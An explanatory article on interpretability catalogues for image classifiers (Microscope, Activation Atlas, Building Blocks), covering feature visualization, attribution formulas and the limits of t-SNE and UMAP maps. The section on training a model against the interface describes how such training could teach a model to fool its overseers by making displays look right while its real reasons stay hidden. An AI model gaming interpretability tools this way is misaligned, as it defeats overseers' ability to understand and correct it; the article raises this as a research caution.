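# OpenAI Microscope, the Activation Atlas and Building Blocks: browsable catalogues of what vision models detect

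## What are these catalogues, and what does a reader need to know to use one?

The Building Blocks interfaces, the Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope are three collections of pictures that show the inside of image-recognition networks. Researchers at Google and OpenAI published them between 2018 and 2020, and OpenAI added a newer kind of model to Microscope in 2021. An image-recognition network learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. As it learns, it develops thousands of small detectors that nobody designed, and the collections let a reader browse these detectors and see what kinds of image activate them. They are part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

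A typical entry puts a synthetic picture next to a set of photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set out the method behind all three collections, discusses a detector labelled 4a:143. This detector is better described as responding mostly to fur texture than as detecting dog heads, which is what a reader would probably conclude from a single synthetic picture. A computer generated that picture to excite the detector as strongly as possible, and it looks like the tops of dogs' heads, with pairs of eyes and edges that curve downward. But when the researchers generated several pictures at once and required them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curve upward. The photographs that excite the detector include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

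### Inside a convolutional network

The network in this example is InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014 also called GoogLeNet. It takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. These numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before.

A layer consists of units. A unit is one learned detector with a fixed set of weights, and it works on a small window of the grid. It multiplies the numbers in the window by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise:

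activation = max(0, constant + sum of weight × input over the window)

The unit repeats this calculation at every position of the grid with the same weights, so an ear detector can find a dog's ear on either side of the photograph. This repetition makes the network convolutional. Most of the literature calls a unit a neuron or a channel, but usage varies. *Feature Visualization* reserves "neuron" for one detector at one position, while later articles mostly use the word for the detector as a whole.

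Layer 4c, about halfway through InceptionV1, has 512 units, and each unit produces an activation at every position in a 14 by 14 grid over the image. One photograph therefore produces 100,352 activations in that layer alone. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents these numbers as a cube, with two dimensions for the position in the image and the third for the units. A slice through the cube at one unit is a map of where in the photograph that unit responded. A column at one position is a list of 512 numbers, called the activation vector, which records how strongly each unit responded to that part of the photograph.

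Between some layers, the network shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The grid goes from 28 by 28 positions in the layers whose names start with 3, to 14 by 14 in those that start with 4, to 7 by 7 in the last two. A position in a late layer therefore draws on a much larger part of the photograph than a position in an early one. After the last of these layers, the network averages each unit's activations over all positions and forms 1,000 weighted sums of the averages, called logits, one for each class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all 1,000 logits.

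Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled photographs so that the correct class receives a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure specifies an ear detector or a fur detector. When such detectors form, it is because they help to tell the classes apart.

### InceptionV1 and its layer names

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which the team built for that year's ImageNet challenge, a competition in classifying photographs. The challenge had about 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The team's entry won, with the correct class missing from its five best guesses for 6.67% of the images. To get that result, the team averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. The catalogues depict a single network, and a single network using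 one crop per image had an error rate of 10.07%.

Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine modules, which follow three plain convolutional layers. Each module runs windows of different sizes side by side and stacks the results. Interpretability researchers call the modules' outputs mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, or 3a to 5b for short. In 4c, for instance, 128 units use a window of one position, 256 use three by three, 64 use five by five, and another 64 work on a pooled copy of the input. The nine outputs hold 5,488 units in all, from 256 in 3a to 1,024 in 5b. A label such as 4c:447 gives the layer and then the unit's number, which is only an index.

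InceptionV1 became the standard network to study partly because its units are easy to interpret. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and added that they were still investigating why. Because researchers picked it for this quality, findings from it may not carry over to other networks. Its use also grew because each new article could build on units that earlier ones had described. OpenAI's post launching Microscope compares such networks to the model organisms of biology, the few species that many laboratories study in depth. The same post mentions five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation. A unit number identifies a detector only within one version, so a claim about "4c:447" is ambiguous unless the writer names the version.

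### Synthetic pictures and photographs

The synthetic picture on a unit's page is a feature visualization. It is made by changing an image while the network's weights stay fixed, the reverse of training. The computer feeds random noise through the network, records the unit's activation, and calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would affect that activation. It then changes the image slightly along the gradient to raise the activation, and repeats the process with the new image. Most of the images in the paper *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 of these steps.

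Done naively, this fails. The image fills up with fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly and looks like nothing at all. Such patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong. Some constraint has to steer the search towards images that resemble real ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal in a general form:

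x* = argmax (Φ(x) − R(x))

Here Φ(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and x* is the image that maximizes Φ(x) − R(x).

*Feature Visualization* relied mainly on two other methods. The first randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels before every step, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that works only when every pixel is in place loses its effect, while an eye or a patch of fur still excites the unit. The second method adjusts the strengths of waves of different fineness instead of single pixels, with a similar correction for colours, which tends to reduce fine-grained noise. A stronger constraint is to add another network that has learned what photographs look like. This can make the results almost photorealistic, but then it is hard to tell which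 details come from the unit and which from the added network.

The same procedure can be used with other targets. It can raise a class's logit, which gives a picture of what the network associates with that class, such as "fireboat". In the experience of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, this gives better pictures than raising the class's probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the other classes' logits. The Activation Atlas depends on the procedure's ability to target a whole activation vector.

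The photographs on the page are dataset examples, which require no optimization. A program runs the network over a large set of images, records how strongly the unit responds to each, and displays the highest-scoring images or crops of them.

Feature visualizations and photographs each make up for a weakness of the other. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies unit 3b:379 in detail. Many of the photographs that activate it most are of clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs might take it for a clock detector, but its feature visualization is a plain curve. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that everything in an optimized image like this is there because it made the unit respond more, so the image is evidence of what causes the response. A photograph of a clock contains a curve, a dial, numerals and usually a wall, and doesn't show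 which of these the unit responds to.

Photographs show how a unit behaves on the images a network actually processes. They can reveal a second kind of trigger that the optimization missed, such as the spoon. They can also cover the unit's whole range of responses if they are sampled that way. Unit 3b:379, for example, is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so a page that shows only the strongest examples leaves out most of what the unit does.

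Requiring several synthetic pictures to differ from one another narrows the gap between the two methods. For unit 5a:9, the pictures show several sorts of ball. For 4e:55, they show cats, foxes and cars, so this unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The requirement can also add details that don't belong in the pictures, such as eyes.

Synthetic pictures of early units often look like wallpaper because each unit covers only a small patch of the image and the optimization excites it at all positions at once. The repetition is therefore not part of what the unit detects. In pictures of curve detectors, the two sides of the curve have opposite hues because the detectors respond more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a browsable set of pictures for the units from 3a to 5b, recommends starting with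 4c, where the pictures include palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes. According to the same appendix, most of the pictures are nonsensical collages by 5b, and a reader has to rely on the photographs.

### From single pictures to catalogues

Attempts to give an overview of a whole network predate these collections. In 2014 Karpathy, in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, took 50,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the 4,096 activations that each produced in a late layer of a network. He then used an algorithm called t-SNE to arrange the photographs on a plane, with those that had similar activations close together. The map shows which photographs the network treats as alike, but a viewer has to guess which features make them alike. Nguyen and colleagues studied individual units instead. For the unit that represents the class "grocery store", they sorted the training photographs of that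 class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster, and started the optimization from these blurry averages instead of from noise. This produced separate pictures of rows of produce, a cashier and a storefront. The method gives a fuller account of what a unit detects, but it still covers only one unit at a time.

The first of the main projects was *Feature Visualization*, published in November 2017, whose appendix, made by Ludwig Schubert, already had the basic format of a catalogue of units. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed in March 2018 and the Activation Atlas in March 2019. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) presented the atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, and Carter (2019) announced it on Google's research blog as a collaboration with colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020,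 and the technology news site Synced (2020) was describing its pages by the 16th of that month. In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported on the units of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions, and Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov added CLIP to Microscope. Chris Olah and Schubert worked on all five projects and Shan Carter on the last four. Alexander Mordvintsev, whose experiments from 2015 were the starting point for the Building Blocks interfaces, co-wrote the first two. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were also the main developers of Lucid, the software library that later generated the pictures in Microscope.

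Each collection has a different kind of entry. The Building Blocks interfaces start from one photograph, and the display changes with the photograph. For a picture of a Labrador retriever, they show the units that respond to it, including a floppy-ear detector, together with an attribution, which is an estimate of how much each response contributed to the model's answer. An activation atlas covers one layer. Its makers took one activation vector from each of a million photographs, grouped similar vectors and made a picture of each group's average, so an entry represents a combination of activations that is common in that layer. In Microscope, each entry is a unit and doesn't depend on a particular photograph. OpenAI gives the example of a claim that unit 4c:447 detects cars and is built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237, which readers can check by looking at the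 three units' pages.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compare units to letters of the alphabet and common combinations of units to words, and argue that a list of letters gives a poor idea of what a language can express. They acknowledge that an atlas shows only the combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and does not show which units went into each one. A catalogue of units shows the individual units, but leaves the reader to work out how the network combines them.

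## How do the Building Blocks interfaces explain one image?

A page about a unit shows what the unit responds to in general, but not whether it affected the network's answer for a particular photograph. The interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* are designed to show this. Their main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, for which "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" are both reasonable answers. The interfaces combine feature visualization and attribution with matrix factorization, which condenses thousands of activations into a few groups.

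### Semantic dictionaries and activation grids

Several of the examples use layer 4d. It has 528 units and a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so one photograph produces 103,488 activations there. Cutting this cube of activations by position gives 196 activation vectors, and cutting it by unit gives 528 maps. The article also discusses cutting the cube into single cells, each with one unit's activation at one position.

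A semantic dictionary shows the cells at a single position. The program runs the photograph through the network, takes the activation vector at the position the reader points to, and sorts its 528 activations from largest to smallest. It then puts a feature visualization of each unit next to its activation. The version published with Lucid shows the four strongest units, each with a bar for its strength. The visualizations don't depend on the photograph, so the program takes them from a sheet prepared in advance. Making the sheet takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

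Some of the pictures for the puppy resemble a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. In their announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan contrast such pictures with the statement that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which means little even to an expert. They and their colleagues chose pictures over words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Other units may detect things with no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

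The ranking orders units by how strongly they respond, but a strong response may have little effect on the model's answer.

Building Blocks uses activation grids to show the whole photograph at once. For each of the 196 positions in layer 4d, the computer optimizes a picture to match the entire activation vector and puts it at the corresponding place in a mosaic. In another version, the area of each tile is proportional to the magnitude of the activation vector, so the tiles are small where the layer detected little. Grids for successive layers show edges first, then more complex shapes and parts of objects.

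Some of the continuity between neighbouring tiles in these grids comes from the code that generates them. Lucid's *Activation Grids* explains that optimizing the tiles independently can produce one dog snout that faces left next to another that faces right. The improved code therefore builds each tile partly from image components that it shares with tiles whose activation vectors are similar. Each tile also has its own parameters and could still turn into any image. But because of the sharing, continuity between tiles isn't good evidence that the network represents the puppy as one continuous object.

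### Attribution to positions, units and other layers

Neither display explains why the network favours one class over another. For this, the authors use a simple form of attribution:

attribution = activation × ∂(class logit)/∂(activation)

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the class's logit rises as the activation rises. Suppose that a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3 at some position, and that the "Labrador retriever" logit rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in that activation. The attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A pointed-ear unit with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.4 has an attribution of −0.8, so it counts against the class. A grass unit with an activation of 5 and a gradient of zero contributes nothing, although it would come first in a semantic dictionary. Together, the three contribute 0.7. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

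Adding up the attributions of all 528 units at one position gives the attribution of that position. The article's interface calculates this for every position and all 1,000 classes, condenses the results into colours, and lays these over the activation grid. A reader who points to a tile sees which classes it supports most. Traditional saliency maps use a heat map to show which pixels influenced one class. Building Blocks argues that a pixel means little without its neighbours and that even a change in brightness alters it. Asking whether the floppy ear detected at a position mattered is closer to how a person would explain the answer.

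Adding up a unit's attributions over all 196 positions instead gives a single attribution for that unit. This separates the ear detector from the snout detector, which the map of positions combines, but no longer shows where in the photograph the evidence was. The interface partly makes up for this by showing a heat map of the unit's activations when the reader points to the unit.

The same calculation works between layers if the response of a later unit or position replaces the class logit. Clicking on a unit then shows the earlier units that contributed most to it and the later units that it supports most. A reader can follow a chain from a texture to an ear to a class.

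For maps of positions, Building Blocks also modifies the gradient, because InceptionV1 shrinks its grid through max pooling, which keeps only the largest activations. If two neighbouring activations are 4 and 3, the ordinary gradient assigns all the credit to the 4, although a slight change in the photograph could reverse their order. The resulting maps are noisy and have checkerboard patterns. Building Blocks instead divides the credit in proportion to the activations, so that the two receive 4/7 and 3/7, and cancels out the checkerboard. The maps become easier to read, but they no longer show the exact gradient of the network that classified the photograph.

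### Grouping units for one photograph

Hundreds of units are still too many for a person to go through. Many of them respond together, though, so a few well-chosen groups can stand in for them. To find groups, the authors flatten the cube into a table with one row per position and one column per unit, and apply non-negative matrix factorization. This approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

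activation of unit u at position p ≈ sum over groups g of (strength of g at p) × (weight of u in g)

The algorithm looks for the non-negative strengths and weights that minimize the squared error. Each group's strengths form a map of where it is active, and its weights define a combination of units that can be shown as a feature visualization. With six groups, 4,344 numbers replace the 103,488 activations in layer 4d.

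The restriction suits activations, which are never negative. It also prevents groups from cancelling one another out. The restriction makes the approximation less accurate, but in the authors' experience the groups seem more independent and meaningful.

Attribution works for groups as well. The program multiplies each group's share of the activations by the gradient and adds up the results. A notebook published with Lucid does this for six groups in 4d on the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, numbered here from left to right by where each is strongest:

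| Group | Attribution to "Labrador retriever" | Attribution to "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 are strong evidence for the dog and weak evidence against the cat, while groups 5 and 6 favour the cat. Group 4 supports both classes almost equally.

The algorithm fits the recipes to the activations of one photograph, so another photograph needs new groups. No combination of the puppy's six recipes would match the activations from a picture of flowers well. Because the groups change with each photograph, a reader cannot look one up in a catalogue the way they can look up a unit.

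Grouping also loses information. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in three newer image classifiers. Non-negative factorization of a late layer left a relative error of 0.57 to 0.75, where zero is a perfect reconstruction. Principal component analysis, a standard method that allows negative numbers, had a slightly lower error of 0.54 to 0.73, but its groups changed much more from one subset of images to another. These results support the use of non-negative factorization in Building Blocks, but they also suggest that a few groups can omit a large part of what a layer computes. Fel and colleagues factorized many images of a class together, so the error for a single photograph may differ.

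The groups also depend on which table is factorized. Factorizing the activations gives groups that summarize what the layer detected. Factorizing the gradients would show what could change the answer, and factorizing the attributions would show what produced it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) built a similar interface for a network that plays the video game CoinRun and found that attributions usually gave more relevant groups. They computed the groups from a few thousand frames so that each group kept its meaning throughout the game. On unusual frames, however, a significant part of the attribution often fell outside all the groups, and the interface displayed this remainder separately.

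### The grammar of interfaces

The article treats these displays as examples of a larger set of possible designs, which it describes with a grammar. An interface consists of elements. Each element shows a type of content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style, such as feature visualizations or a heat map. The content belongs to a "substrate", meaning one or more layers divided into cells, positions, units or groups. Operations can filter the content or carry it over to another substrate. In these terms, a semantic dictionary presents the activations of a hidden layer's units as feature visualizations.

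The article's opening figure compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". Its substrate is layer 4d, divided into units, each shown by a feature visualization. An operation filters the units by their attribution to the two classes, so the reader sees those that matter for the comparison. Pointing to a unit adds another element, a heat map of its activations over the photograph. The reader can then check whether the evidence for "Labrador retriever" comes from the puppy or from elsewhere in the picture.

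Building Blocks also uses the grammar to find designs that nobody has built. Koh and Liang had developed a way to estimate how much individual training photographs influence a model's answer. With those photographs as another substrate, an interface could show which of them did most to make the floppy-ear detectors respond, or to make these detectors raise the score for "Labrador retriever". Other designs could compare two models, or the same model at different stages of training. The grammar makes such combinations easier to find, but an interface is only as reliable as the techniques it combines.

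### Do units keep their meaning from one image to the next?

A semantic dictionary uses the same picture for a unit in every photograph, which makes sense only if the unit's meaning stays roughly the same. *Building Blocks* bases its confidence in this assumption on the photographs and varied pictures examined for *Feature Visualization*. It acknowledges that many units are less clear-cut and that some are polysemantic. A dictionary could show a car for a unit that responds to both cats and cars, even if the photograph contains only a cat. The paper suggests showing several pictures for such units, or using combinations of units as entries. It also argues that an imperfect detector can still be useful, and that its mistakes can be interesting in themselves.

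*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) provides a little evidence, from a network with the same architecture, that units keep their meaning across images. It describes units that contributed to the answers for photographs of different classes, apparently for the same reason each time. Unit 3a:52 picked out glare, and 4c:76 picked out red areas. These are selected examples, so they show that some units keep their meaning but not how many do.

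### How reliable is the attribution formula?

The formula assumes that the gradient at the current activation also holds for all smaller values down to zero. Two examples adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the output equals a unit's activation, y, up to a maximum of 1. If y is 2, the output is 1 and a small change in y has no effect, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, even though y produced the whole output. Now suppose the output is zero until y reaches 1 and then equals y − 1. If y is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the attribution is 1.1.

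A common remedy is integrated gradients, which raises the activations from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each activation by its average gradient. The attributions then add up to the total change in the output. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. The simpler formula gives each an attribution of 1, which adds up to twice the actual output. Integrated gradients gives each 0.5 if the two are raised together, but it gives all the credit to the second if the first is raised before it. The result can therefore depend on the route, a problem that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls path-dependence.

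Building Blocks replies that attribution between adjacent layers is sound, apart from possible technicalities about correlated inputs, because the relationship between those layers is essentially linear. For layers further apart, it relies on the authors' experience that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from pixels.

Later work has confirmed the argument from linearity for the last layer before the logits. A logit in InceptionV1 is a constant plus a weighted sum of the averaged activations in 5b, so the contributions from 5b add up exactly to the logit minus the constant. Fel and colleagues proved that in the corresponding layer of any such network, activation times gradient gives the best possible ranking by three standard measures, which are based on how the output changes when groups are removed or added. *ConSim* (2025), a framework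 for testing explanations, adopted the formula partly because of this proof. In experiments on another classifier, Fel and colleagues found that importance estimates became less faithful in earlier layers.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) compared attribution at the pixels with attribution at later layers. The researchers combined four photographs of different classes into one image and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the correct photograph. At the pixels, activation times gradient placed positive attribution almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. Its accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer in seven networks, including InceptionV1. This agrees with the experience reported in the Building Blocks article, but the results for middle layers were still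 poor in the two networks that the researchers examined most closely. The article's main examples use layer 4d, which has three more modules between it and the logits, so this evidence is weaker for them. The test also measures only where attribution falls in the image, so it doesn't show whether the formula credits the right units.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested units directly by removing them one at a time and recording how far the logit of the top class fell. They did this for the ten units that each method ranked highest on each of 100 photographs. The drop correlated at 0.92 with activation times gradient but only 0.07 with activation alone, which is a good reason not to judge importance from the order of a semantic dictionary. They cautioned that the 0.92 is partly an artefact, because removing a single unit is much like calculating a gradient.

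Their own measure, conductance, scored 0.79 on that test but did better on another. They used each method to choose units for telling five classes apart, then trained a simple classifier on those units alone. With five units, the classifier was right 69% of the time using conductance and 57% using activation times gradient. With 20 units, it was right 88% and 84% of the time. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer. Activation times gradient finds many of the important units, but a better method was available within months of the Building Blocks article. The Building Blocks authors had expected such improvements and designed the interfaces so that another method could replace theirs.

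Hilton and colleagues made that replacement in their CoinRun interface, which uses integrated gradients, but correlated inputs caused problems in practice. Their buzzsaw detector had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it, although buzzsaws are always dangerous in the game. Their best guess was that correlations between features were responsible. Suppose that coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, and that seeing them should raise the predicted chance of success by 2%. A network can learn to add 1% for each, or to add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls, and its predictions will be much the same. Attribution would report either set of weights correctly, but a reader who saw the second would wrongly conclude that walls are a bad sign. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for input features, which is that no ranking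 of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once when they are strongly correlated.

Integrated gradients also have a more general limitation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, including integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the change in the output. It proves that, without strong extra assumptions, we can't conclude that these attributions help a user predict a model's behaviour on altered inputs better than random guessing. The reliable way to check an attribution is therefore to change the network and see what happens.

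Hilton and colleagues did this by editing their network's weights to make it ignore the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses from other causes hardly changed. The interface had identified a real cause of the network's behaviour. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible in the original game, the share rose to 32.20%, so the network must also have had ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not show.

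### Training a model against the interface

The article also raises the possibility of using the interfaces during training. Their techniques are differentiable, so a training procedure could adjust the network's weights according to what the interface displays. People could then give feedback on how a model reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves. This might help with problems such as discrimination, which can affect a model's behaviour too subtly to notice from the outputs alone.

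Building Blocks warns that such training could teach a model to fool its overseers. It would reward any change that makes the display look right, even if the model's real reasons stay the same. The saturation example shows how this could happen. If an unwanted feature drives a unit well past the point where the output stops rising, the formula assigns the unit no contribution, even though the output depends on it. The article recommends caution and more research but offers no specific safeguard, and it reports no experiment on whether training would find such solutions.

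## How is an activation atlas made, and what can be read from it?

An activation grid shows how one layer responds to one photograph. To learn what the layer can represent in general, a reader would have to compare the grids of many photographs and find what they have in common. Carter and colleagues automated most of this work in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. The atlas resembles a map, with regions of animal heads, water, text and so on. Making one takes between several minutes and several hours.

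### Sampling a layer

The team chose a million photographs at random from the ImageNet training set. They kept one activation vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges of the grid, where the image border affects the activations. For layer 4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

A layer with 512 units has too many possible combinations of activations to list. Even if each unit could only be on or off, there would be 2^512 combinations, nearly all of which would never occur. Sampling from photographs finds combinations that do occur, but anything missing from the photographs is also missing from the atlas. Rare objects also supply few vectors. If a million photographs are spread evenly over 1,000 classes and each supplies one vector, there are 1,000 vectors per class. An object that appears in only one class and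 fills a twentieth of each photograph in it would then supply about 50 of the million vectors.

Carter and colleagues used the training set to show what the network had learned to recognize. They suggest the same method could help someone inspect an unfamiliar collection of images, with the atlas summarizing what a known network detects in it.

### Arranging the vectors on a plane

The next step turns each list of 512 numbers into a point on a plane. The team used an algorithm called UMAP for atlases of whole layers and the older t-SNE for atlases of single classes.

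t-SNE first calculates how close each vector is to every other, relative to the rest:

closeness of j to i = exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²) ÷ sum over all other vectors k of exp(−|x_i − x_k|² / 2σ_i²)

Here |x_i − x_j| is the distance between vectors i and j in the full space, and σ_i sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance. The algorithm chooses σ_i so that each vector has the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. The atlas used a perplexity of 50, according to *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019), which compares the atlas with another way of summarizing a layer. t-SNE then gives each vector a point on the plane, calculates closeness between the points with a similar formula, and moves them step by step until the two sets of closeness values match as well as possible. The penalty is large for separating two close neighbours and much smaller for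 misjudging the distance between two vectors that were far apart.

UMAP follows the same principle but starts by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours. It then pulls linked points together on the plane and pushes other, randomly chosen points apart.

Because both algorithms mainly preserve which points are neighbours, some features of the map mean more than others. *Ptolemy* (2026), a system that uses UMAP to map data analyses, ranks closeness between neighbouring points as the most reliable feature, followed by membership of a cluster. A long distance shows only that two points are unrelated, not how unrelated they are. The axes are arbitrary, so it doesn't matter whether a region is at the top or the bottom. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of published research, found that researchers commonly interpreted distances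 between clusters even in maps that do not preserve them.

Even the gaps between clusters can mislead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that we cannot always infer from a t-SNE plot how strong the original clusters were. Their proof uses the formula above. Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and each term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels out. Suppose that vectors are 1 apart within a cluster and 10 apart between clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 9,900 to each gives 9,901 and 10,000, or distances of about 99.5 and 100. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

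This construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, whereas an atlas has a million points and only hundreds of dimensions. The proof therefore doesn't show that any published atlas contains false clusters, but it does mean that a wide gap on a plot is not enough to establish a wide gap in the data. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often places extreme outliers inside ordinary clusters, so an unusual activation vector could be hidden among common ones in an atlas.

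The ranking in *Ptolemy* may overstate how far even neighbours can be trusted. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no layout with a fixed number of dimensions can keep all neighbours close and all other points apart. The number of dimensions needed for a typical network of neighbours grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of points. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces false clusters to the way t-SNE and UMAP calculate positions for a given set of points without learning a continuous rule for turning a vector into a position, so they can split vectors that form a continuous whole in the full space.

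Carter and colleagues also warn that an atlas can be very sensitive to the settings used to make it, and that UMAP and t-SNE could produce different atlases from the same vectors. Two neighbouring pictures are therefore only a hint that the network represents their contents similarly, and important cases are worth checking against the original vectors.

### Averaging the vectors in each cell

A million points are too many to illustrate, so the program draws a grid over the plane and averages the activation vectors in each cell. It can scale each cell's picture by the number of vectors in the cell. This size is easy to misread because it depends on how tightly the algorithm packed the points. *ibUMAP* (2026), which presents a new way to compute UMAP layouts, warns that the area and compactness of clusters in its own maps do not show how dense the original data are.

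An average is a good summary only if the vectors in the cell are similar. For example, if one unit detects fur and another detects water, the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) average to (5, 5), which is 45 degrees away from both. A picture made from this average would plausibly look like something wet and furry, and the reader would have no way of knowing that neither of the original image patches contained both fur and water.

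The layout should keep such different vectors in separate cells, but Rathore and colleagues found signs that it can also separate related vectors. They sampled 300,000 activation vectors from layer 4c of InceptionV1 and analysed them in the full space. Their method, called mapper, sorts vectors by length into overlapping ranges, finds clusters within each range, and links clusters that share vectors. In one part of the resulting graph, a cluster of 381 vectors led to two branches, one dominated by animal legs and the other by human faces. That cluster contained vectors from photographs of rugby players and elephants, which have both legs and faces, and of wigs.

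When the researchers marked the same vectors in a UMAP layout and a t-SNE layout, the vectors were scattered all over the plane. To check that the split was not an artefact of their own method, they used principal component analysis to project about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding part of the space. The vectors from the two branches formed clusters distinct from their neighbours. This is a selected example, and the researchers made the layouts themselves rather than using the published atlas. But an atlas based on such a layout would spread the vectors over many cells and average them with unrelated ones, so the split would disappear.

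An alternative is to find clusters in the full space and illustrate their centres. Carter and colleagues tried this with three clustering methods but judged the pictures to be worse and less interpretable. They also wanted readers to be able to zoom in, which is easy with a grid because the program can divide each cell into smaller ones. They acknowledge that their judgement was subjective and that the choice of method remains open. Choosing a method by how clear its pictures are is risky, because clearer pictures could make the network look more orderly than it is.

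The cell size is also somewhat arbitrary, like the bar width in a histogram. Large cells can average away an important feature, while small cells produce too many pictures to take in. In some of the interactive atlases, the cells become smaller as the reader zooms in, so a feature missing from the overview may appear at higher zoom.

### Making the pictures and labels

For each cell, the computer optimizes an image until its activation vector, h, matches the cell's average, v. The usual measure of a match is the dot product, h·v, which multiplies the activations of each unit in the two vectors and adds up the results. The atlas uses a different objective:

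(h·v)^(n+1) / (|h||v|)^n

This equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls to 0 as the angle grows to 90 degrees.

Suppose that v is (1, 0), so the image should excite the first unit and leave the second inactive. One candidate image produces the activations (3, 4) and another produces (2, 0). The first has the higher dot product with v, 3 against 2, even though it excites the wrong unit more than the right one. With n = 1, the first scores 3²/5 = 1.8 and the second scores 2²/2 = 2, so the second now ranks higher. With n = 2, the gap widens, with scores of 1.08 and 2. Activation outside the target direction doesn't affect the plain dot product, so an image optimized for it can fill up with features unrelated to the cell.

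The formula also means that the length of v doesn't affect which image scores best, since doubling v doubles every candidate's score. Two cells with the same mixture of activations, one weak and one strong, would therefore get equivalent pictures, so the reader can't tell from a picture how strongly the layer responded. The team also used whitening, which rescales the activation space so that it is no longer stretched in some directions. They found that this could improve the pictures but did not fully understand why.

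Finally, the program estimates how much each activation vector contributed to the logits of all 1,000 classes, using activation times gradient as in Building Blocks. It averages these attributions over each cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average. As with the pictures, averaging can hide differences between vectors, and the label can be a class that none of them supports most strongly. Suppose half the vectors in a cell contribute 4 to "doormat" and 0 to "sandbar", the other half do the reverse, and all of them contribute 3 to "ant". The averages are 2, 2 and 3, so the label is "ant". Carter and colleagues describe the top classes in early layers as fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its surroundings does little to identify an object.

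### The regions of layer 4c

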